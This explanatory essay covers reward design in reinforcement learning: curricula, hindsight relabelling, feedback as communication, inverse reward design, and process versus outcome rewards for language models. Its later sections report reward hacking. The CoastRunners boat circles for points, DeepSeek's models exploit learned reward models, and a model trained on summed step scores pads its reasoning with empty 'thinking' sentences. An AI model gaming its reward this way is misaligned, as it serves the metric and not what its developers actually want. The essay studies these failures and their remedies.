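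Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, make a similar complaint about shaping and propose a way to avoid it. The designer lists her objectives and keeps asking why each one matters, so "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time" and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". She then looks for a way to measure each resulting objective and chooses weights by comparing possible outcomes.

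This procedure still allows hints in the reward. If the chosen terms don't give the agent enough to learn from, the designer may add shaping terms. If she can't observe a result during training, she may reward something that causes it. One of Shi and Knox's own examples uses peak acceleration or jerk to measure collisions, which would also penalise a driver for braking hard to avoid one.

Language models have made complicated rewards easier to write. Eureka (2023), a system from Nvidia and several universities, used GPT-4 to write and revise rewards for simulated tasks. These rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

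Eureka works like the two-level search of Singh and colleagues, except that a language model proposes the candidate rewards. The search ranks them by an outer score, so it soon discards a useless hint, regardless of why the model included it. But this only moves the designer's problem from choosing a reward to choosing the outer score, which has to capture what the designer wants, or the search will favour robots like the flailing humanoids.

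### Starting from human play

A designer who wants to keep her beliefs out of the reward can put them into the agent's starting values, as Sutton and Barto recommend, or into its starting policy. The original AlphaGo (2016) put human knowledge into its starting policy. DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict human moves in about 30 million positions from games between strong players, and it learned to predict the move correctly 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself and improved by learning from wins and losses alone. After this training, it won more than 80% of its games against the network that had only imitated people.

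An agent that first learns by imitation to play like a good amateur already wins some of its games, so the pass-or-fail reward gives it useful information from the beginning. Because the reward is still only for winning, the agent loses nothing by dropping a human habit that turns out to be bad.

It may never try the alternative, though. An agent that begins with human openings gets most of its experience from positions that follow human openings. AlphaGo Zero offers some evidence of this. DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games and compared the two. The one that had learned from people was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. (The human-trained network in this comparison did not go on to learn from self-play, so it doesn't show that a human start would have held the program back for good.)

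Demonstrations are also hard to get for unusual machines. *Bicycle Acrobatics* notes that large collections of recorded movement exist for humanoid and four-legged robots but not for bicycles, and that a reward describing a flip in detail is often impractical to write. In its method, LineRides, the designer sketches the manoeuvre as a simple line. Although the line prescribes a path, that path is part of what someone asking for a backflip wants.

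### Starting closer to the goal

The designer can also leave the reward unchanged and give the agent easier tasks first. In the 20-choice example, suppose she makes the first 19 choices correctly and lets the agent make only the last. The agent succeeds half the time, so it finds the right choice in two episodes on average. She then starts it one choice earlier. It has already learned the last choice, so it again succeeds half the time while it learns the new one. After 20 stages, or about 40 episodes, the agent has learned the whole sequence from the same pass-or-fail reward.

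Each result is most informative when the agent succeeds about half the time, so the aim is to keep the success rate near there. The agent learns as little from a task it passes 99% of the time as from one it fails 99% of the time. Researchers have used easier tasks in this way for decades. In the 1980s, Oliver Selfridge, Sutton and Barto worked on pole-balancing programs that had to cope with changing requirements. Section 17.4 of the textbook describes a related technique that the psychologist B. F. Skinner used to train animals, in which the trainer changes what earns a reward as the learner improves. There the reward does change, but it ends up as the one the designer wanted from the start.

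In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and hold it at a target in the air, with a reward that depended only on whether the box was in the right place. At first they couldn't train it. The arm learned once they started half of the training episodes from a single recorded state in which it was already gripping the box. They later found that they didn't need the recorded state if they sometimes put the target on the table, where the arm could reach it without lifting the box.

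The designer's beliefs still matter here because she chooses where the agent practises. In the 20-choice task, she has to know the correct first 19 choices to set up the first stage. If a task has two solutions and she starts every episode somewhere along one of them, the agent may learn that one perfectly and never find the other, even if the other is shorter.

### Changing the physics

Training wheels make a child less likely to fall without changing what counts as riding a bicycle. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, tried the equivalent in simulation. According to Heim and colleagues, she started with an easier version of the physics and gradually changed it into the original.

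Heim and colleagues took the idea to a real robot, a single leg on a boom that learned to hop. Its reward was its average speed, or nothing if it landed in a way that might damage it. Two numbers determined its behaviour: the angle around which the hip swung and the size of the swing. With so few settings, they could map which combinations earned any reward at all. They then took weight off the robot and mapped them again:

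| Weight of the robot | Share of settings that earn any reward |
|---|---|
| Full (600 g) | 20% |
| 84% (505 g) | 25% |
| 69% (415 g) | 46% |

Outside these regions the robot learns nothing, because every small change to its settings also earns a reward of 0. When Heim and colleagues started it there at full weight, it wandered at random. Removing less than a third of the weight more than doubled its chances of starting somewhere useful. This is easy to do, because most new robots carry batteries or other equipment that an engineer can remove for early training. A typical run took about ten minutes, and the best reached 0.35 metres per second.

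The agent may learn something that no longer works when normal conditions return. The best settings for the lightest robot were only just inside the region that earned reward at full weight. If the robot hadn't quite finished learning when the weight went back on, it could end up outside that region, again with no reward to learn from. Heim and colleagues therefore used the middle weight as an intermediate step. They could see from a map that they needed this step, but most designers don't have such a map.

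A page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *shaping the reward landscape without shaping the reward*, treats changing the physics and changing the starting position as two versions of the same idea, since both alter the task without changing the reward. *CycleRL* also varies the physics, but does so to keep the controller from depending on details of the simulator that a real bicycle won't share. It randomises the simulated bicycle's physical properties, its starting position, and the speed and heading it has to follow. The designers' knowledge goes into the ranges they choose, and the agent gets no practice with conditions outside them.

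### Relabelling failures

Andrychowicz and colleagues describe a hockey player who misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning program would learn only that the shot failed, but a person can also conclude that it would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Hindsight Experience Replay trains a policy that takes a goal as input along with the state, so the same agent can aim for many targets. After each episode, the program stores what happened with the original goal. It also stores a second copy in which it replaces that goal with a state the agent did reach, such as the last one, and recalculates the rewards so that the copy contains a success. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes this as producing many more positive signals while keeping the meaning of the task intact. The agent never earns reward for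 missing its target, because the reward in the second copy is for reaching a different goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested this on a puzzle much like the 20-choice example. The agent sees a row of $n$ bits and a target row, and flips one bit at a time. It receives −1 at every step until the two rows match. A standard learning algorithm could solve the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it easily managed 50 bits, which have more than $10^{15}$ possible rows.

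Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach and lift a box into the air. In each task, the arm earned −1 per step until the object was close enough to the target. They contrast this reward with the five carefully weighted terms that Popov and colleagues had used for stacking bricks. Policies trained in simulation also worked on a physical arm.

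They found that relabelling worked better with this plain reward than with a shaped one. They suggest that shaped rewards often "constitute a compromise on the metric we truly care about".

Suppose the box has to end up within 5 centimetres of the target, but instead of rewarding success, the designer subtracts the square of the box's final distance in centimetres. One policy always leaves the box 6 centimetres away, for an average penalty of 36. Another puts it exactly on the target half the time and 10 centimetres away the other half, for an average penalty of 50. The first policy gets the higher shaped reward even though it never succeeds. This reward can also discourage early practice, since a clumsy first push usually moves the box the wrong way and brings a larger penalty than leaving it alone.

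This is evidence against one kind of hint used with one family of methods. A more carefully designed shaped reward might still work, and Popov and colleagues did get their arm to stack bricks. But it shows that a sparse reward is sometimes less of a handicap than the arithmetic suggests, because the program can learn more from each failure.

Relabelling still depends on where the agent happens to go. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance from the starting point. When the real goals are far away, the agent becomes good at reaching places near the start instead. Luck can also mislead it. If a bad shot bounces off a post and rolls to a corner of the rink, relabelling records it as a successful attempt to reach that corner, although the same shot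 would nearly always end up somewhere else.

The method also requires the designer to supply a test that a program can apply to any state, and a way to find a goal that the state satisfies. This is easy when the goal is a position for a box. For a household robot, she would need a test for whether the kitchen is tidy, and relabelling can't help her write it.

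## What changes if the agent treats the reward as evidence of what its designer wants?

A two-year-old uses the toilet for the first time, and his parents give him a sweet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it must be the right thing to do because his parents rewarded it. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent acts on the first conclusion, but some researchers have built agents that treat a reward as evidence of what the person who gave it wants.

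### Teaching a dog to go home

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they give rewards. In their first experiment, 39 people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the flowerbeds. The garden was a grid of nine squares. A four-step path ran up the left side and along the top to the house, and the remaining four squares were flowerbeds. Participants watched a different dog make each of the 24 possible moves and responded to each one on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

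Suppose a participant praises every correct move (+0.5) and scolds every wrong one (−0.5). A dog walks three steps along the path, turns down through two flowerbeds and steps back to the start. Stepping out of the flowerbeds is a correct move, so the lap has four correct moves and two wrong ones, for a total reward of 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. A dog that maximises reward will keep doing laps. Even if the day ends after ten steps, it gets more reward by fitting in a lap before it goes home.

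The real participants gave this lap an average total of 1.20. Of the 39, 36 gave responses with at least one profitable loop. Ho and colleagues counted loops through the flowerbeds only if the participant had said that a dog would find that mixture of punishment and reward worth having.

Most participants followed one of two patterns. Fifteen rewarded moves in the right direction and punished the others. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, so their dogs could collect praise by walking back and forth.

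The instructions told people to teach a route, so it isn't surprising that they rewarded individual steps. It would be more telling if they kept doing so after seeing a dog exploit their praise. Ho and colleagues tested this in three further experiments with 180 people in each. Every participant trained a virtual dog or child that learned from their feedback, and expected a bonus based on how well it performed afterwards. Some of these learners maximised reward. Others treated each response as a sign of whether the last move was correct, and worked out which route the teacher probably had in mind.

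People managed to train the learners that treated rewards as signs of what the teacher wanted. The reward-maximising learners came to stay on the path, but many kept collecting praise there and never went into the house. Their teachers did not reduce the praise any more than other teachers did. Learners that planned ahead with a map of the garden were harder to train than those that relied on trial and error, because they were better at finding loops that let them keep collecting praise.

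In simulations, a teacher trained every type of learner, including the reward-maximising one, by giving a large reward for reaching the house and punishing walking backwards or entering the flowerbeds.

One result partly supports the view that people can teach by incentives. When a dog improved steadily, participants gradually praised it less. After it had performed perfectly for seven days, the lap through the flowerbeds was worth only 0.19 on average, not significantly different from 0. But participants were still rewarding each correct step, and other loops may still have produced a positive total reward.

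These sessions were short and used simulated learners, so someone who trained a real dog for months might notice the problem. But expertise doesn't seem to prevent it, since most of the trained researchers in Booth and colleagues' food and water game also overlooked how rewards add up.

People also seem to interpret rewards and punishments this way when they receive them. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless but communicative punishment to work as well as a harmful one (*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, 2021).

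### Feedback on what the agent usually does

A person's response to an action can also change as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a goal without crossing certain squares. For the first two rounds, some participants saw a dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares, some saw one that took a safe but roundabout route, and some saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave its first step these average scores:

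| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Average feedback in the third |
|---|---|
| Crossed the forbidden squares | 9.8 |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

The same step earned praise when the dog had improved and criticism when the dog had stayed the same or got worse. An ordinary reward function can't reproduce this, because it gives a fixed number for each action in each state.

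MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback is closer to a quantity known as the *advantage*:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

An action's advantage is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, minus the return from following $\pi$ throughout. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves criticism. The best action's advantage falls from 2 to 0 as the agent adopts it, which fits the way people praise a dog less as it improves.

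Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback $f$ to change the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy, $\alpha$ is a step size, and the fraction is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise makes an action more likely, and criticism makes it less likely. The agent doesn't estimate how much praise it could collect later, so it has no incentive to go in circles to collect more praise.

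If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH settles on a policy that no small change would improve. In practice, the trainer has to judge the current policy by watching the agent, and may judge it wrongly. COACH also can't correct for a trainer who praises every step on the path, since it would reinforce steps in both directions along it.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a small wheeled robot with a camera. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in less than two minutes each. To teach one of them, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and rewarded it. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

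TAMER, an earlier method than COACH, uses feedback to estimate a fixed reward for each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. In a comparison with COACH, TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several steps. It could also forget what it had learned. After the trainer had given the robot many rapid rewards for staying still, one more reward lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely.

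This demonstration had one trainer, who was also one of the researchers, so it gives little idea of how well COACH would work for an ordinary owner. People also differ in what they mean by silence. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback, but Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) had already designed algorithms for trainers who use a lack of feedback as a signal.

### Working backwards from a written reward

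COACH needs a person to watch the agent and respond. Most designers instead write a reward function in advance, test it in a few environments and then use the agent elsewhere. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed a method for this case. The agent assumes that the designer chose her reward because it produces good behaviour in the training environment. From this it works out what she might really want, and it acts cautiously wherever the possibilities conflict.

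In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She forgets about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. Her written reward is a proxy that leaves out something she cares about. An ordinary agent may drive straight into lava when it later encounters it.

The method starts with a model of how Alice chooses a reward:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\right]\right)$$

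The reward Alice writes puts weights $\tilde w$ on features such as grass and dirt, and $w^*$ is the set of weights that matches what she wants. $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\xi$ is the route the robot takes there when it follows her written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ is the sum of the features along that route. In words, Alice is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in training is good by her own standards. $\beta$ measures how reliable she is. When it is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is high she nearly always chooses one of the best rewards available.

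The robot knows what Alice wrote and needs to infer what she wants, so it reverses the model with Bayes' rule:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*)$$

A small made-up example shows how this works. Each step costs 1. On the training map, the robot can cross the grass in 6 steps or go round it in 10. Alice can choose between a reward that penalises grass, which sends the robot round, and one that ignores grass, which sends it across. She chooses the penalty, and the robot considers two explanations, with $\beta = 1$:

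- If Alice thinks grass is harmless, going round is worth −10 to her and crossing is worth −6. The chance that she would choose the penalty is $e^{-10}/(e^{-10}+e^{-6})$, about 2%.
- If she thinks that crossing the grass does 10 points of damage, going round is worth −10 and crossing is worth −16. The chance that she would choose the penalty is over 99%.

If the robot began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, it now gives only about a 2% chance to grass being harmless.

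It can't learn anything about lava in this way. The training map contained none, so Alice's reward would have worked equally well there whatever she thought of lava. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that crossing lava is worth −100, 0 or 100 to her. It now has to choose between 6 steps through lava and a detour of 10:

| Worth of crossing lava | Route through lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
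| −100 | −106 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 100 | 94 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |

A robot that chooses the route with the best average reward will drive through the lava, even though it knows how uncertain its reward estimates are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each route by its worst case, which is −106 for the lava and −10 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

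### Does it work?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, while 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. Robots that used the method drove into lava less often than robots that maximised the written reward.

In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test map, one sensor read some lava squares as the target, and the other read them as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally could rely on the wrong sensor and go to the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot inferred that Alice's reward didn't show which sensor to trust, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

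In the hardest tests, the robot received 50 measurements of each square instead of a label for lava. Inverse reward design worked about as well as before when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements. When each square first had to be classified as dirt, grass or target, the robot using inverse reward design did worse, as did the robot that took her reward literally. The classifier could mistake lava for the target.

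These tests show that the inference can work, but a program played Alice, and in the simplest tests it picked her reward at random. The tests therefore don't show how well the method handles mistakes that people actually make.

The robot's caution can also make it miss good outcomes. In the table above, it gives up a possible 94 points because it never tries the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expect it will need to ask its designer questions when the possibilities conflict.

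In principle, the same inference could make hints less harmful. Suppose a designer penalises a self-driving car for changing lanes and trains it on roads without pedestrians. The car could infer either that the designer dislikes lane changes themselves or that she dislikes collisions and expects lane changes to cause them. If a pedestrian then steps off the kerb, the best action depends on which explanation is right. A cautious car would look for an action acceptable under both, such as braking.

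This works only if the car considers the second explanation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their method can't be expected to perform well unless the possibilities include something close to the true reward. Their rewards are also weighted sums of known features, and each inference requires the robot to solve a planning problem, which is slow in a complex environment.

### Many goals, the same behaviour

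Even a perfect model of the designer can leave the agent unsure what she wants. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much an agent could learn about a reward from unlimited evidence of different kinds. The results apply to *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an agent infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They also matter for inverse reward design, because one of its approximations treats the behaviour that the written reward produces in training as an expert's demonstration.

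Some of the remaining uncertainty is harmless. In the three-state example, an expert who goes straight to the goal might be earning 1 for reaching it, or that reward plus potential-based shaping. An agent that infers the wrong reward will still behave correctly, even if the environment changes.

Other differences remain hidden until the environment changes. Suppose a robot steps onto an icy path and slips left or right with equal probability. All of these rewards give the step the same average value of 5:

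| Reward for slipping left | Reward for slipping right | Average in training | Value if it always slips left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| −90 | 100 | 5 | −90 |

An expert on this path would behave the same way under each of these rewards, so a robot that watches her can't tell them apart. But if the robot moves to a path that slopes to the left, the rewards assign very different values to its actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever an action's possible results, or their probabilities, differ in the new environment. For any number, there is a reward that fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in training and gives the action that average value in the new environment.

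The proof requires that the reward can depend on where the robot ends up. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this particular ambiguity disappears. The theorem shows what is possible, and a robot that prefers simple rewards might well guess 5 for both directions. Its success would then depend on that preference being right, because the evidence doesn't determine the reward.

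Instead of watching an expert, an agent can ask a person which of two behaviours she prefers. It may learn more if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she always picks the better one, the agent learns her order of preference but not how strong each preference is, which it needs to know when an action could turn out well or badly. Under a standard model of human error, she picks an option worth 1 point more than the alternative about 73% of the time, and one worth 4 points more about 98% of the time. The agent can work out the size of the difference from how often she chooses each option, but only if her errors follow that pattern exactly.

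Evidence from several environments can help. A robot that had also seen the expert on the sloping path could rule out some of the rewards in the table. So a reward tested on more varied maps gives the robot more information about what Alice wants, but still no information about kinds of terrain that none of the maps contain.

### Designers who make the wrong kind of mistake

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer can make mistakes, but that she is less likely to choose a reward the worse its results in training. The people who trained the dogs in Ho and colleagues' study don't fit this assumption, because most of them gave rewards that would lead a reward-maximising dog to walk in circles. If a robot assumed that they had chosen those rewards for the resulting behaviour, it would conclude that they wanted the dog to walk in circles.

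The boat in CoastRunners creates a similar problem. It learned to score points by circling in a lagoon on the same course where it trained. If an agent calculated how to maximise the game's score on that course and assumed that OpenAI had approved of the result, it would take the circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted. The method is better suited to rewards that work in training and fail somewhere new.

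The robot's conclusion also depends on how reliable it assumes the designer is. In the grass example, it put the chance that grass is harmless at 2% when $\beta$ was 1. If it sets $\beta$ to 0.1 because it thinks Alice is careless, that chance becomes 38%. The robot also assumed that she could have chosen a reward without a grass penalty. If her software included the penalty in every available reward, her choice is no evidence about whether grass is harmful, and the chance should stay at 50%.

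*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow settings. Standard models usually assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but psychologists have found that both assumptions are often wrong. It therefore matters in practice whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal.

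The evidence on how much a wrong model matters is mixed. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. They also cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues, which found that the results were sometimes catastrophic when agents were wrong about which options a person was choosing between.

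An agent that tries to learn both what people want and how they make mistakes may be unable to separate the two using the reward alone. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, one participant's reward made an agent stand at the water and drink forever. An agent given that reward could conclude that the participant wanted this, or that the participant wanted it to eat and failed to add up the rewards. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because some of the simple explanations that fit a person's behaviour are badly wrong about what the person wants. To choose between the two explanations of the drinking reward, the agent needs other information, such as the game's scoring rule or an answer from the participant.

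## Should a language model be rewarded for its answer or for its steps?

Most of the people who trained Ho and colleagues' virtual dogs rewarded steps along the path instead of waiting for the dog to reach the house. Developers of language models, which are programs that generate text piece by piece, face a similar choice. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can reward the answer or the reasoning steps.

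In the terms used so far, the state is the question plus everything the model has written, an action is the next step, and the episode ends with the answer. Adding a given step to a given text always produces the same new text, so the only randomness is in which step the model picks.

### A wrong step to the right answer

Suppose the question is to write 16/64 in lowest terms, and the model produces this solution:

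1. The fraction is 16 over 64.
2. Cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom.
3. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is right, but step 2 is nonsense. The same trick turns 12/24 into 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2.

An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, so this solution earns 1. A process reward scores every step. If a step earns 1 when the solution contains no mistake up to that point, the three steps earn 1, 0 and 0.

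A short program can compare an answer with a key, but judging a step usually takes a person who understands the problem. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the judgement. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the two kinds for a question $q$ and a solution $x$:

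$$p = \text{ORM}(q, x) \qquad\qquad p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$$

The outcome reward model (ORM) estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that step $x_t$ is correct, given the question and the earlier steps. Both are estimates by a trained model, unlike a comparison with an answer key. Much of the disagreement about whether to reward steps or answers is about how far to trust such estimates.

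### School mathematics in 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people read solutions with right answers and count how many contained a wrong step.

For the approach based purely on answers, they showed a model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, kept those with the right answer and trained the model on them. They repeated this for several rounds. For the approach based on steps, they trained the model to imitate solutions written by people. They also tried using reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem:

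| How the model learned | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

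Models trained on final answers solved nearly as many problems as models trained on full solutions, with far less human work, since an answer key needs only a number for each problem. But their reasoning was worse. For example, one model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks every 2 days, but wrongly stated in its explanation that "there are 2 days in a day".

The figures for reasoning are rough because the two people who judged each solution didn't always agree. The rate for the first row was 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both saw it, and 31.7% if one was enough. The range for the second row was 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap.

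Uesato and colleagues trained the outcome reward model only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the correctness of the answer only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a good step was easier for the model than working out the answer itself. When they trained a model on this reward model's scores instead of the answer key, the share of right answers whose solutions contained a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

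Whether to reward the answer or the steps probably depends on the subject. A wrong step in a school problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so detecting wrong steps helps a model predict answers. It wouldn't help if most fractions worked like 16/64, where cancelling the 6s is a wrong step but gives the right answer, 1/4.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Six months later, researchers at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for scoring steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a version of GPT-4 and a harder set of problems called MATH. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A process reward model trained on these labels then scored whole solutions by multiplying its step probabilities:

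$$\text{score}(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to about 0.08, so nine good steps can't make up for a bad one.

GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process reward model selected one with the correct answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

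The outcome model had trained on different and far more numerous solutions, so this comparison wasn't like for like. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. When models trained on the same solutions, step labels still gave better results than outcome labels. They think Uesato and colleagues had too few step labels to find much difference in final answers. Lightman and colleagues' own curves suggest that a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and that step labels become more effective than outcome labels as their number grows.

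They did not train GPT-4 on the scores, though. A model trained on such scores can learn to write the kind of text that a reward model wrongly scores highly, whereas picking the best of 1,860 solutions exploits the reward model's mistakes only if GPT-4 happens to have written such a solution. Even so, on the easiest problems the outcome reward model did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because the larger set contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The process reward model did not get worse on those problems, but it also made mistakes. For example, it accepted a solution that counted 5 ways for two people to swap balls of the same colour when there were 10.

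### DeepSeek goes back to answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model trained mainly by rewarding correct answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored answers or steps, because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long training. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

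DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek-R1, got one reward for a correct answer and another of equal weight for putting its reasoning between the required markers. A program compared mathematical answers with the key and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning at this stage, because it suspected that human patterns would limit what the model could discover. Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what an agent should achieve, not how it should do so, rests on much the same idea.

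For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training method compared each one's reward with those of the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and we ignore the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes every word of the right solutions more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. A solution that reached 1/4 by crossing out the 6s in 16/64 would get the same 1.73 as one that simplified the fraction correctly.

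On the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for either. On MATH-500, the problems Lightman and colleagues had held back for testing, it scored 95.9% without a reward model to choose among its solutions. These results show that a developer can get very far without scoring steps, but not that rewarding answers is better than rewarding steps, because DeepSeek also started from a newer model.

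The starting model also explains why such a sparse reward worked. It had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on some text written by other companies' models, and it could solve about one AIME problem in six before reinforcement learning began. So human knowledge about how to reason did go into R1-Zero, through its starting policy.

### What readable reasoning cost

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek first trained the final model, DeepSeek-R1, on several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style to make its reasoning more readable. An intermediate version scored 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. After further training, the final model scored 79.8%.

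DeepSeek also added a reward for sticking to one language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek gave its model an extra reward for reasoning in the language of the question. If 180 of 200 words of reasoning on an English question are in English, the model earns an extra 0.9. This rewards how the model works, whether or not its answer is right. DeepSeek reports that the reward made performance slightly worse, but kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

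Readable reasoning belongs in the reward by the test given earlier, because DeepSeek wanted it even if it meant fewer right answers. But the formula is only a proxy for readability, since a model can write incomprehensible reasoning entirely in English.

The bonus can also have more influence than its size suggests. If all 16 solutions to a question are right and equally well formatted, only their language scores can differ. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies even a small difference, so on easy questions the model trains on language alone.

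For requests with no answer key, such as creative writing, DeepSeek did use learned reward models. The one for helpfulness judged only the final response, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because training with them for longer led the model to exploit them.

### Extra steps for extra reward

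If a language model's reward is the sum of its step scores, the model can raise it by adding empty steps. Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 2.6. If the model adds five sentences such as "Let us think carefully about what the question asks", and the reward model gives each of them 0.95, the total rises to 7.35. These sentences play the same role as the trips back to A in the three-state loop.

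*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that this happened in training. The summed scores were highest for steps that sounded like thinking, and the model learned to write only those, without ever solving the problem. The remedy it proposes is to score each step by the lowest score from that point on:

$$G_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n)$$

Here is how the two rules treat a made-up solution with a mistake in its third step, without discounting:

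| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Lowest from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 (mistake) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An extra sentence that scores 0.95 raises the sum but not the minimum, so padding a solution no longer increases its reward. The values also stay between 0 and 1 however long the solution gets, which makes training more stable.

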